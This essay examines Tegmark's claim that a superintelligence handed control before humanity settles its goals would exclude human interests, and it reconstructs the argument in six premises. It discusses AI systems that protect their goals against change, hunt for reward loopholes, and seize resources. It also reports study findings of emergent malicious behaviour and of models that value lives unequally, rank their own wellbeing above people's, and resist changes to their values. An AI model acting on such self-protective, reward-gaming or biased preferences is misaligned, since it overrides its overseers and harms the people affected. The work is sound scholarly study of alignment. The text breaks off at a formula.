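# Whether a superintelligence given control before humans settle their ultimate goals would exclude human interests

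## The claim and the terms it uses

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark claimed that if humans cede control to a superintelligence before they have rigorously answered certain old philosophical questions, "the answer it comes up with is unlikely to involve us". Those questions are what meaning is, what life is, and how people should strive to shape the future of the universe. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans in virtually every domain.

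The sentence closes a short essay that argues informally, without experiments or theorems, so the claim depends on the steps of that argument. Tegmark starts from physics, where everything is an arrangement of elementary particles, and asks which arrangement a machine that controlled all of them should aim for. He finds none that is both definable and desirable, and bases his warning on that. He does not quantify "unlikely" or give a date.

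Most parts of the argument are older than the essay. The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began from nearly the opposite worry, that humanity would not survive unless it built such a machine early. Good expected the machine to design still better machines, in an "intelligence explosion", and thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asked how to build an AI that stays benevolent however far it improves itself. Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even a system with a harmless goal can be harmful, because goal-seeking systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract the tendency. The philosopher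 Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asked whether people could set the starting conditions of an intelligence explosion so that humanity survives it. Tegmark cites all four but objects that much of this literature takes the notion of an ultimate goal for granted.

### Superintelligence, goals and optimisation

Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in what they compare the machine with. Good compared his with any single person. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A machine that outthinks every individual might still lose a contest with all of humanity working together, so the comparison matters a good deal to anyone who fears a machine that seizes power. It matters less for Tegmark's claim, in which humans hand over power and capability determines how thoroughly the system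 can then reshape the world. The degree of capability is also not fixed in advance. Constantin (2026) reported at the end of November 2026, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent a superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase.

An ultimate goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this a final goal. *Friendly AI* (Tegmark, 2017) describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to play the board game Go as well as possible, and which might rebuild the Solar System as a gigantic computer to do so. The computer is a means to the ultimate goal of playing well, so the system would drop it for a better one.

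Goal-directed behaviour doesn't require feelings or wishes. Yudkowsky's example is a thermostat that switches on the heating at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74, steering the house towards 73. A more sophisticated agent has a model of how the world is and a description of how it should be, and chooses actions that it predicts will bring the world closer to that description.

Optimisation is choosing actions so that the world scores as high as possible on a goal. Write *U*(*w*) for the score that the goal gives to a possible world *w*, and *P*(*w* | *a*) for the probability that action *a* leads to that world. An optimiser then picks the action with the highest expected score:

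$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{w} P(w \mid a)\, U(w)$$

Human wellbeing can affect this choice only if *U* counts it directly or if it happens to help with something else that *U* counts.

### What it means to cede control

Ceding control means letting an AI system decide the course of the world when humans can no longer overrule its decisions or take back control. This combination of breadth and finality distinguishes ceding control from several things that resemble it.

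Delegating a task is narrower than handing over control. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to go to the airport has given up the steering, but the trip ends and the passenger can stop the car. Tegmark argues that people can state a clear goal for a chess game or a car journey because they know the time horizon and the context, whereas a goal for the entire future of life has no limits except the laws of physics. Success at delegated tasks is therefore weak evidence that anyone could write down a goal for the unlimited case. Even a very large task can be delegated. An AI that runs a whole city's traffic has not received control in this sense if the city council can switch it off.

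People who take a machine's advice still make the decision themselves. Good (1962) imagined future machines as "oracles" and thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one, under the control of the United Nations. But a government that cannot check its oracle's advice and cannot safely ignore it has given up much of its control in practice, whatever its formal powers.

When people hand over control, they make the decision; when a system takes control by force, they don't. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, warned of both in November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he wrote that humanity might lose control to unconstrained AI self-improvement and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. A system that seizes power already has a goal, and it gives people no chance to ask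 whether their own goals are settled. A handover at least allows them to prepare, so the word "before" in Tegmark's claim matters in practice. People might also transfer control gradually, through many small delegations that become too disruptive to reverse. At that point they have ceded control, even if nobody chose the overall result.

A settled goal is an ultimate goal that humans have worked out and endorsed well enough to hand to an agent they cannot correct later. That standard is higher than the one for an assistant who will come back with questions, where a rough instruction is good enough. Tegmark's version is close to the strictest possible. He writes that, leaving quantum effects aside, a truly well-defined goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, and he adds that physics may not have a well-defined end of time. A looser standard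 might be enough, but how much looser is one of the main points in dispute, as is which humans have to endorse the goal.

### Three grades of exclusion

Tegmark writes in his essay's abstract that the future is unlikely to "contain" humans, which means extinction. In the last line he writes that it is unlikely to "involve" them, which could mean something milder. Exclusion of human interests covers three outcomes: humans die out, humans survive without influence or adequate means, or humans lose nearly everything they value. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, draws a similar distinction in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a call for prohibition. The preamble lists economic obsolescence and disempowerment alongside extinction.

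"Influence" here has to mean something weaker than control. Otherwise humans would lose it by definition at the handover, and the conclusion would be trivial. In Yudkowsky's "Sysop Scenario", a superintelligence acts as an operating system for all the matter in human space. It holds all physical power, but nobody can be killed, harmed or altered without explicit permission, and people keep complete freedom in their own affairs. Such a system, if it worked as described, would exclude nobody's interests, because people's wishes would still determine what happens to them even though they had ceded control.

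An argument for one of the three outcomes may not establish the others. Bostrom compares humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If people ended up in the same position, they would lose their influence but would not necessarily die out, since gorillas have not.

A superintelligence could preserve humanity and still lose what people value. One goal on Tegmark's list of those that physics could define is to maximise the fraction of all matter that has the form of a human being. A superintelligence with this goal would produce more humans than have ever lived, but would have no reason to give them friendship, freedom or anything to do. Tegmark also infers that a superintelligence with a rigorously defined goal could do better by eliminating people, but eliminating the whole species would not serve this goal. Maximising the amount of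 consciousness in the universe, another goal on his list, is not a much better guide to what people want. Tegmark asks whether 10 billion people in unbearable suffering are really better than 9 billion happy ones.

Humans could go extinct without the loss of nearly everything of value, though this is harder to picture. Suppose the last humans die peacefully of old age and leave behind artificial minds that love one another, make music and do mathematics. Whether much has been lost depends on whether one values people or the things that people have cared about. Readers can agree completely on what would happen in this case and still disagree about whether it is repugnant or consoling.

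### The argument in six premises

Tegmark does not number the steps of his reasoning, and he leaves some of them unstated. A reconstruction that makes them explicit has six premises:

1. A superintelligence in control steers the world by a stable ultimate goal.
2. If humans have not settled that goal, something that does not track their interests supplies it.
3. Optimisation drives what the goal omits to a minimum.
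4. Pursuing the goal takes power and resources that people need.
5. Moral knowledge would not correct the goal.
6. No other reason would lead the superintelligence to spare people.

So, if humans cede control before they have settled the goal, the superintelligence excludes human interests.

If the premises about a stable goal and its source are true, a superintelligence in control would steadily push the world towards something that nobody chose with people in mind. This pressure does harm only by two routes, and Tegmark's 2017 essay illustrates both. The first is omission (premise 3), which leads most directly to the loss of what people value. In Tegmark's example, a passenger asks a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible and arrives chased by helicopters and covered in vomit, because the passenger specified speed but not comfort. The second route is the use of resources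 (premise 4), which Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is meant to support and which leads to destitution or extinction. Here Tegmark's example is the builders of a hydroelectric dam, who flood an anthill because they need the valley, though they have nothing against ants.

The last two premises each rule out a way the conclusion could fail. The first is that a sufficiently intelligent system might work out that what it was doing was wrong, and stop. The usual answer is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any ultimate goal. The second is that the system might leave people alone for non-moral reasons, which Tegmark does not discuss. He also does not clearly hold the argument's first premise, since he doubts that a superintelligence would keep the goal it started with. The reconstruction is therefore somewhat stronger than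 his text, and refuting one premise does not automatically refute him.

The six premises are matters of likelihood, so the chance that all of them are true is lower than the chance that any one is. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all six are true is then 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, which barely justifies calling a future that involves humans "unlikely". This calculation understates the argument a little, because omission and competition for resources can each do damage alone. If only one of those two premises has to be true, and they fail independently, the figure rises to 0.9⁴ × 0.99, or about 65 per cent. But anyone who gives the premise about moral knowledge even odds cannot get above 50 per cent this way, even if the other premises are certain. Doubt about a premise does not show that people would be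 safe, since they might be harmed in some other way.

Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, similarly breaks the central argument of Bostrom's book into linked theses, ending with the extinction of human civilisation. One thesis is that an early superintelligence would have the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on Earth under its control. Many critics doubt this thesis. The argument about ceding control doesn't need it, because in that case people have given the superintelligence the means themselves.

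### A missing goal

Much work on AI safety concerns a different failure, in which humans know what they want but the machine ends up pursuing something else. In 2017 Tegmark divided this problem into three: making an AI learn human goals, adopt them, and retain them as it grows more capable. He left the question of what "our goals" are to a later part of his book, and the 2014 claim is about that question. Solving all three problems would let engineers give a superintelligence any ultimate goal and have it keep that goal forever. This would not help if nobody had worked out which goal to give it, and it might even make matters worse, because the superintelligence would keep a bad goal too.

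The two problems are more closely connected than this suggests. In 2001, Yudkowsky distinguished between getting an AI to make a certain decision correctly, getting it able to learn what is friendly to humans, and getting it to want to learn. He regarded the content of its morality as a small part of the design. He thought programmers would almost certainly make mistakes about content, so the important thing was an architecture that could recover from them. In his design, as the Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI* summarises it, the AI treats its current goals as hypotheses about friendliness, which may be wrong or incomplete. He wrote that with such an architecture, even someone who answered the AI's ethical questions on gut instinct might succeed, though he stressed the "might" and expected competent designers to have firm ideas about content anyway. If he is right, humans could hand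 over control before settling the goal, so long as they had settled how the machine should find it. Tegmark's claim would then be too strong, because the questions he lists would not all need rigorous answers first.

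## Whether an ultimate goal can be defined and kept

Settling a goal before handing over control protects people only if the goal still makes sense to a machine that understands the world far better than they do, and the machine keeps it. The argument's first premise, that a superintelligence in control steers the world by a stable ultimate goal, assumes both conditions. Tegmark doubts both, for different reasons.

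### Human words and physical quantities

His doubt about definition starts with the utility function, the term economists and AI designers use for the score *U* that a goal gives to each possible world. A "goodness" function for the whole future would have to assign a number to every possible arrangement of the universe's particles, and there are more than a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) of them. It should give higher numbers to arrangements that a representative human prefers. But the vast majority of arrangements contain no stars, planets or people, so nobody has any experience to judge them by.

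Tegmark doesn't think ordinary moral words can define an ultimate goal. He says humans have preferences only because evolution produced them, and he traces "good", "meaningful" and "happy" to evolution, along with "delicious" and "sexy". Such words work well enough among people in familiar surroundings, but a superintelligence might find that they have no exact definition.

Some physical quantities should stay well defined however much the machine learns. Tegmark goes through several, but each has a problem as a goal. Without gravity, maximum entropy means a uniform universe in which nothing changes. "Causal entropy", which the researchers Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed as a hallmark of intelligence, stands in for future opportunities, so a machine that maximised it would keep its options open and have no reason to take any. A machine whose only goal was to predict the future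 might prefer a universe in which little happened. Maximising computation would turn planets into computers. The amount of matter in the form of a particular organism is as easy to define for *E. coli* as for humans. Integrated information, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's proposed measure of consciousness, does not distinguish happiness from suffering.

The goals people care about may have no exact definition, and hardly anybody wants the goals on the list that do. Tegmark adds that humans appear to be a historical accident and "aren't the optimal solution to any well-defined physics problem".

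Taken literally, that last claim is too strong. A function that scores 1 if the Earth's surface stays as it is today, and 0 otherwise, is as well defined as entropy, and its optimum includes people. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar construction for behaviour. For any policy an ordinary agent might follow, there is a utility function that gives the maximum score exactly when the agent's latest action fits the policy. These functions are contrived, and nobody would want an Earth that never changed. But they show that Tegmark's list supports only the narrower conclusion that no simple physical quantity yet proposed has a flourishing humanity at its maximum, and designers aren't restricted to simple quantities.

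A goal also doesn't have to rank every arrangement of particles separately. "Make as many paperclips as possible" covers a googolplex of arrangements by grouping together all those with the same number of paperclips. A thermostat similarly groups arrangements by temperature. Such a coarse goal leaves out almost everything about the world, which matters a great deal for the third premise, but an agent can still pursue it.

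The lack of a well-defined end of time is not fatal either. Everitt and colleagues give their agents a total utility that adds up over time instead of depending on a final state:

$$\tilde{u} = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1} u_t, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

Here *u*ₜ is the utility at step *t*, between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ makes each step count a little less than the one before. The total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), so it is well defined even if time never ends. But discounting also makes people in the far future count for almost nothing, so choosing γ means taking a position on a serious ethical question.

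Another objection is that people often act well on vague goals. Doctors pursue health without an exact definition of it. This works partly because hard cases come up gradually, and patients, colleagues and courts argue about them. A superintelligence that nobody can overrule would have to decide the hard cases itself, including very strange ones, such as whether running a detailed copy of a dead patient's brain on a computer counts as saving the patient. Each decision would make the goal more exact in a way that no human had endorsed. So a superintelligence could act on a vague goal, but the people who gave it that goal would know only roughly what it would bring about.

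### When the world model changes

Tegmark's best example of a goal that stops making sense is an AI told to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it tries to increase compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark suggests that "maximize the meaningfulness of human life" could stop making sense too.

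What happens next depends on how certain the AI is. Suppose it gives probability *p* to the theory that souls exist, and let *N*(*a*) be the number it expects to reach heaven if that theory is true and it takes action *a*. If there are no souls, the number is zero whatever it does. The expected score of an action is then

$$p \cdot N(a) + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p\,N(a)$$

For any *p* above zero, however small, the same action ranks highest. The AI would go on filling churches because of a theory it considered almost certainly false. Its goal would be stable, as the first premise requires, but useless. If *p* is exactly zero, all actions tie, and the goal gives the AI no basis for choosing among them.

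The other possibility is to translate the goal into the agent's new model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, introduced the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent replaces its ontology, or model of what exists, and its goal may no longer be well defined in the new one. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, and its programmers specified this goal in terms of the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

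De Blanc proposes building a map, φ, from the new model back to the old one. The map takes each state of the new model to the old states it most resembles, and can send one new state to several old ones with different probabilities. The agent can then score a new state by translating it with φ and applying *U*, which scores states of the old model. The map depends only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states make no difference.

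To find φ, he looks for a pair of translations, φ and a return map written φ⁻¹, that let each model simulate the other as accurately as possible. In symbols, he minimises

$$\sum_{x}\Big[D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi\big) + D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x\varphi^{-1}\big)\Big] + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\varphi^{-1}\big)$$

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. *Tˣ* contains the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action *x*, and *A* contains the probabilities of what it will observe in each state. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. A good translation therefore makes the two models' predictions match, both for what actions lead to and for what the agent will observe.

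He tested this on a toy case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best result from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. Under the translated goal, the right end scores 1 and every other position scores 0, as most people would have expected.

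The corridor is an easy case because the new model closely resembles the old one. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large models. It might also replace the goal about souls with one that is well defined but horrifying. Suppose that in the old model a soul enters heaven whenever a compassionate churchgoer dies. The new model contains no souls, but compassionate churchgoers still die in it. A translation that matches states by their place in the structure might turn "souls in heaven" into "compassionate churchgoers who have died".

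The Alignment Forum's entry *Ontological crisis* compares the problem to a believer's loss of faith in God, after which the person has to rebuild their preferences around a new view of the world. People often manage this because they have many attachments that don't depend on the lost belief. For example, someone who was kind in order to get into heaven has usually come to care about the people too. An agent with a single ultimate goal has no other attachments from which to rebuild its preferences.

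So a superintelligence could have a stable goal after an ontological crisis, but that goal would depend partly on the rule used to translate the original one. To settle the goal properly, people would have to settle the translation rule too, or find a goal that hardly needs translating.

### Whether a learning agent keeps its goal

Even a goal that stays well defined might not last. Omohundro and Bostrom predict that an advanced agent will protect its ultimate goal, while Tegmark suspects that the agent may outgrow it.

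An agent has reason to protect its goal because a change of goal would affect everything it does afterwards, and it evaluates that change, like any other action, by the goal it has now. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, imagines a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist persuades to adopt the goal of burning books. By the agent's original goal, that would be worse than doing nothing. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, gives the milder example of a chess robot that resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom calls this tendency "goal-content integrity" and limits it to final goals, since an intelligent agent will revise its subgoals whenever it learns something relevant. He thinks it is in a sense more basic than survival, because software can copy itself or change bodies,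 so preserving one particular body may not matter to it.

Tegmark's evidence on the other side comes mainly from people. Children don't always keep their goals as they grow up and become more intelligent. In his 2017 essay, Tegmark asks how many adults are still motivated by watching *Teletubbies*. He sees no sign that such change stops above some level of intelligence, and thinks there may be hints that goals change more as intelligence increases. He also points out that humans were in effect optimised for a single goal, passing on their genes, yet people who understand this routinely defeat it by using contraception. Finally, he asks the reader to imagine being a robot that ants built to share their goals and help them make better anthills. He asks whether the robot, with human-level understanding, would spend the rest of its days on anthills.

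The two predictions assume different kinds of machine. Omohundro and Bostrom assume an agent that can foresee the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goal. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes a similar assumption. Its argument concerns a future AI with a utility function over states of affairs, not today's reinforcement learners, which aim only at reward and may tamper with its source. Tegmark's machine is closer to an evolved creature. Its designers cannot implement a perfect algorithm on limited hardware, so they give it rules of thumb that serve their goal in familiar conditions but may fail elsewhere.

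Everitt and colleagues worked out how much depends on the design. They studied agents that can rewrite their own utility functions at any time. Two ways of valuing a rewrite *m* look similar on paper:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k}\gamma^{k}\,u_{\text{now}}(h_{k}) \,\Big|\, m\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k}\gamma^{k}\,u_{k}(h_{k}) \,\Big|\, m\Big]$$

Here *h*ₖ is the agent's history up to step *k*. The left-hand formula scores the whole future by the agent's present utility function, while the right-hand one scores each moment by whatever function the agent will have by then. In one of their examples, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. This move is ideal by the right-hand formula, since the agent would then score 1 without winning another game. It is a bad mistake by the left-hand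 formula, because an agent that is always satisfied stops trying to win. An agent can also go wrong if its predictions leave out the effects of rewriting itself, because it then cannot tell a rewrite that keeps its goal from one that destroys it.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and evaluates them with its current utility function. "Harmless" here means only that the agent will not modify itself in ways that matter, so the result is not reassuring if the agent started with a bad goal. Their proof strengthens a result in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which showed only that some optimal policy makes no modifications. They prove that every optimal policy is essentially non-modifying.

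The theorem doesn't cover the example of the souls, though, because utility in this model depends on the history of what the agent does and perceives, and a new theory of the world doesn't change what counts as a perception. De Blanc notes that a goal defined over perceptions avoids ontological crises this way. He finds this unsatisfactory because people want an agent to change the world, and one that cares about its inputs may manipulate them instead. The proof therefore shows that the right kind of agent won't choose to rewrite its goal, but not that a goal about the outside world will keep its meaning.

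Tegmark's contraception example is weaker than it looks. People who use contraceptives haven't given up a goal of spreading their genes, because evolution never gave them that goal. It gave them a desire for sex and affection for children, which they have kept. Tegmark makes much the same point when he writes that people are loyal only to their "hodge-podge of emotional preferences". The example shows that a designer can intend one goal and install another, so an AI could disregard the goal its programmers intended while guarding the one it actually had. Changes in childhood support Tegmark's view better, since children do stop wanting things they once wanted for their own sake. But Bostrom suggests that people may let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are, and this reason wouldn't apply to an AI with an explicit goal.

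*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that abandoning a goal is not in itself irrational. Instrumental rationality requires an agent only to take the means to the goals it currently has, so it requires nothing for the sake of a goal the agent has dropped. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper is that AIs may well judge the whole future by their present values anyway, because humans roughly do so and developers have no good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Both points can be right, since an agent that judges the future this way would protect its goal even if rationality alone didn't require it to.

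Those who argue that an AI would preserve its goals also accept exceptions. Omohundro mentions an agent that saves memory by deleting parts of its utility function it never expects to use, and another that deters attackers by making itself value revenge. Bostrom adds an agent that makes keeping its promises a goal, and lets others verify this, so that they will deal with it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* that AIs in highly competitive environments might converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing other agents. Most of these exceptions depend on rivals or trading partners. Such exceptions could change an AI's goal a good deal before humans hand over control, or afterwards if several AIs share it, but a single superintelligence in full control would have little need to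 bargain.

Tegmark's doubt about goal retention is a problem for his own warning. If a superintelligence outgrows whatever goal it starts with, following his advice to answer the great philosophical questions first won't protect anyone, because the machine will outgrow the answers too. He could reply that people should also establish goal retention before ceding control, and in 2017 he did list it among the unsolved problems.

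### One goal or many

The premise also depends on a superintelligence having one ultimate goal, or at least behaving as if it had. Omohundro expects almost every sufficiently powerful AI to end up this way, whatever its original architecture. He relies on a theorem from economics that an agent can be exploited if it does not act as if it were maximising expected utility. Suppose it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep driving from one city to the next, using up fuel only to return to where it started, and others can charge it for every leg. A machine that can inspect itself has a reason to remove such weaknesses before anyone finds them, if the repair doesn't take too many resources.

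The argument is weaker for a superintelligence in control than for a trader in a market. Bostrom, who shares much of Omohundro's outlook, makes the related point that an agent loses little by having incoherent beliefs if it never bets or doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker. Once humans have ceded control to a single system, nobody may be left to exploit it. The system could still waste resources by going in circles, so it has some reason to remove cycles from its preferences. Gaps in its preferences need not cause this waste, because an agent that has no view on whether Memphis is better than Chicago need not drive anywhere, even though no single utility function describes its preferences.

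*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an AI may maximise a rich and broad set of final goals, and that predictions about its behaviour then depend on how it balances goals that conflict. If the balance is fixed, having several goals makes little difference to the premise. An agent that always values one game of chess as much as two games of checkers has, in effect, a single goal that combines them. If the balance shifts with circumstances, as it does in people, the agent may not push the world in a stable direction.

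The construction that Everitt and colleagues use shows that any behaviour of an ordinary agent can be described as the pursuit of some utility function. But if the premise means only this, a machine that looked after people and a machine that ignored them would satisfy it equally well. To support the rest of the argument, the machine must pursue its goal consistently across new situations. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) examined the "messy case of human motivations", Tegmark's physics challenge and other criticisms. He found that they call the theory's validity and scope into question but are "far from conclusive".

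The premise can be defended only in a conditional form. If developers build a superintelligence that plans ahead and judges the future by a fixed standard, it will probably keep that standard, subject to the problem of translation. Nobody has shown that every superintelligence must work this way. One with shifting and conflicting goals would resemble a government of changing coalitions, which may reverse its policies every few years and still decide what happens to everyone who lives under it. Without a single aim, it would put less steady pressure on human interests, but that alone would not make it give those interests any weight.

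## Where the goal comes from when humans have not chosen it

Even if humanity never agrees on an ultimate goal, a superintelligence in control will pursue something, whether one steady goal or a changing mixture. The argument's second premise is that whatever it pursues will not reflect human interests. The goal could come from the developer or state that builds the system, from side effects of training, from the system's own reflection, or from competition in which nobody chooses it. The premise is much more plausible for some of these sources than for others.

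### A goal set by the builder

The people who build the system might choose its goal without waiting for anyone else. They have reasons to include human interests, since they are human themselves and answer to customers, courts or voters. A company whose assistant gives dangerous advice, for example, loses business and has to fix the product. But this pressure works only if the builder can change the system after somebody notices the harm and complains. Once the builder has ceded control, that is no longer possible, so the goal has to be right the first time.

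It is hard, however, to write down what people want. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of a buyer, who may care about price, safety, beauty, reliability and sustainability. Even a buyer who listed two dozen such criteria couldn't say exactly how much more safety matters than sustainability, or whether the scores simply add up. An AI builder who needs something to optimise will therefore use a proxy goal, a measurable or learned stand-in that only partly matches what people want. Proxies tend to get worse when people aim at them. This is known as Goodhart's law. When exam results become the target, teachers teach to the test, and when universities count publications, researchers split their findings into more and thinner papers. Similarly, AI systems that learn from a numerical reward can find loopholes that earn the reward without doing the task.

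Rivalry between states could make the choice of goal worse. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that such a race could lead competitors to keep lowering their safety standards, and that humanity could lose control of the resulting AI. A race would probably affect the AI's goal too, because a government that fears losing has reason to tell its system to secure a lead over the rival, and little time to decide what the system should do afterwards. The government would want the lead as a means to security, but a system that pursued the lead for its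 own sake would have no reason to stop once the country was secure. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, so the United States still has some influence over how strong this pressure becomes.

If the builder chose the goal, it would still reflect somebody's interests. A state might choose a goal that serves its own citizens and neglects everyone else, which would exclude most of humanity but not all of it. The premise that human interests would be excluded is therefore too sweeping in this case, because the goal would probably still reflect them, though badly and unequally.

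### Goals that training leaves behind

A language model's goals come from its training rather than from code its developers write. Developers train the model to predict enormous amounts of text, then adjust it so that its answers earn good ratings. This process preserves tendencies that help the model score well, including some that nobody intended. It also keeps many human concerns in the model, because people wrote the text and raters mark down answers that ignore those concerns. But raters see only outputs, so a tendency that doesn't affect the ratings can survive too, and it might matter a great deal in a system with more power.

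The effects of training can also spread further than developers expect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model began to give malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. It did not do so when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of character that would hide a security flaw in a stranger's program.

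Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what models prefer after training. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. The model had to say which of two outcomes it preferred, answering only "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders. "Prefer" here means no more than "choose more often". They then looked for the utilities that best fitted the choices, using the formula

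$$p_{x\text{ over }y} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}\right)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y*. Each outcome has an average utility *m* and a variance *s*², and the variance allows for inconsistent answers. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If utilities fitted to some of the choices also predict the rest, the model behaves as if it had a single ranking of outcomes.

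This worked better in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes showed cyclic preferences like those in Omohundro's example of the three cities. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, these models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

To see how models weigh lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of *N* lives from each group *X*:

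$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Setting two such utilities equal gives an exchange rate. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life roughly as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life roughly as much as ten Christian lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Probably no developer intended these preferences.

A large ratio can mean that a model strongly favours one group, or that it slightly favours one group and hardly responds to the number of lives at all. If two groups have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the power of the gap in *b* divided by *a*. A gap of 2.3*a* is enough for a ratio of ten to one, and when *a* is small, that gap is small too. These are different faults, though either would be serious in a system that allocated medicine.

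Larger models also tended to give low rankings to outcomes in which they gained coercive power, which is reassuring for a handover. But they were less willing to have their values changed. The researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and larger models disliked these futures more when the reversal was more severe. This resembles the goal protection that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, although Mazeika and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

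### How far the preferences depend on the question

To check whether wording mattered, Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the same questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels, in different phrasings and after long stretches of software logs. The rankings stayed highly correlated, but none of these variations let either model decline to choose.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the middle for every pair. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared. They concluded that models largely construct such answers in response to the question's format. In a wider test of five leading models of the time, trivial changes to survey questions, such as reversing the order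 of the answers, often shifted the models' responses by more than the typical difference between human respondents in different countries.

This criticism is serious, but the original result still has some meaning. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that always answered "A" when indifferent would come out at 50–50 and show no ranking. Something systematic therefore influenced GPT-4o's forced choices, even if it was only a faint association. GPT-4o might also answer "no preference" simply because training taught it to do so when that option is available. A system that ran the world's hospitals couldn't always choose the midpoint, because two patients sometimes need the same bed. If it valued lives equally, it would break such ties evenly, which GPT-4o didn't do in its forced choices.

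All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the forced-choice method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, with questions about religions, animal species, countries and policies. A single ranking predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back for testing. However, a model's ranking may change with each release. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), which inferred the values of 12 frontier models from clinical decisions, treats its results as specific to the model version.

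Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that a single ranking is the right description. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks, including the Moral Machine dilemmas, which ask which person a runaway car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. Random noise around one ranking could not explain how often such patterns occurred, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. The researchers instead modelled each choice as a draw from several rankings:

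$$p_{ij} = \sum_{k} \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

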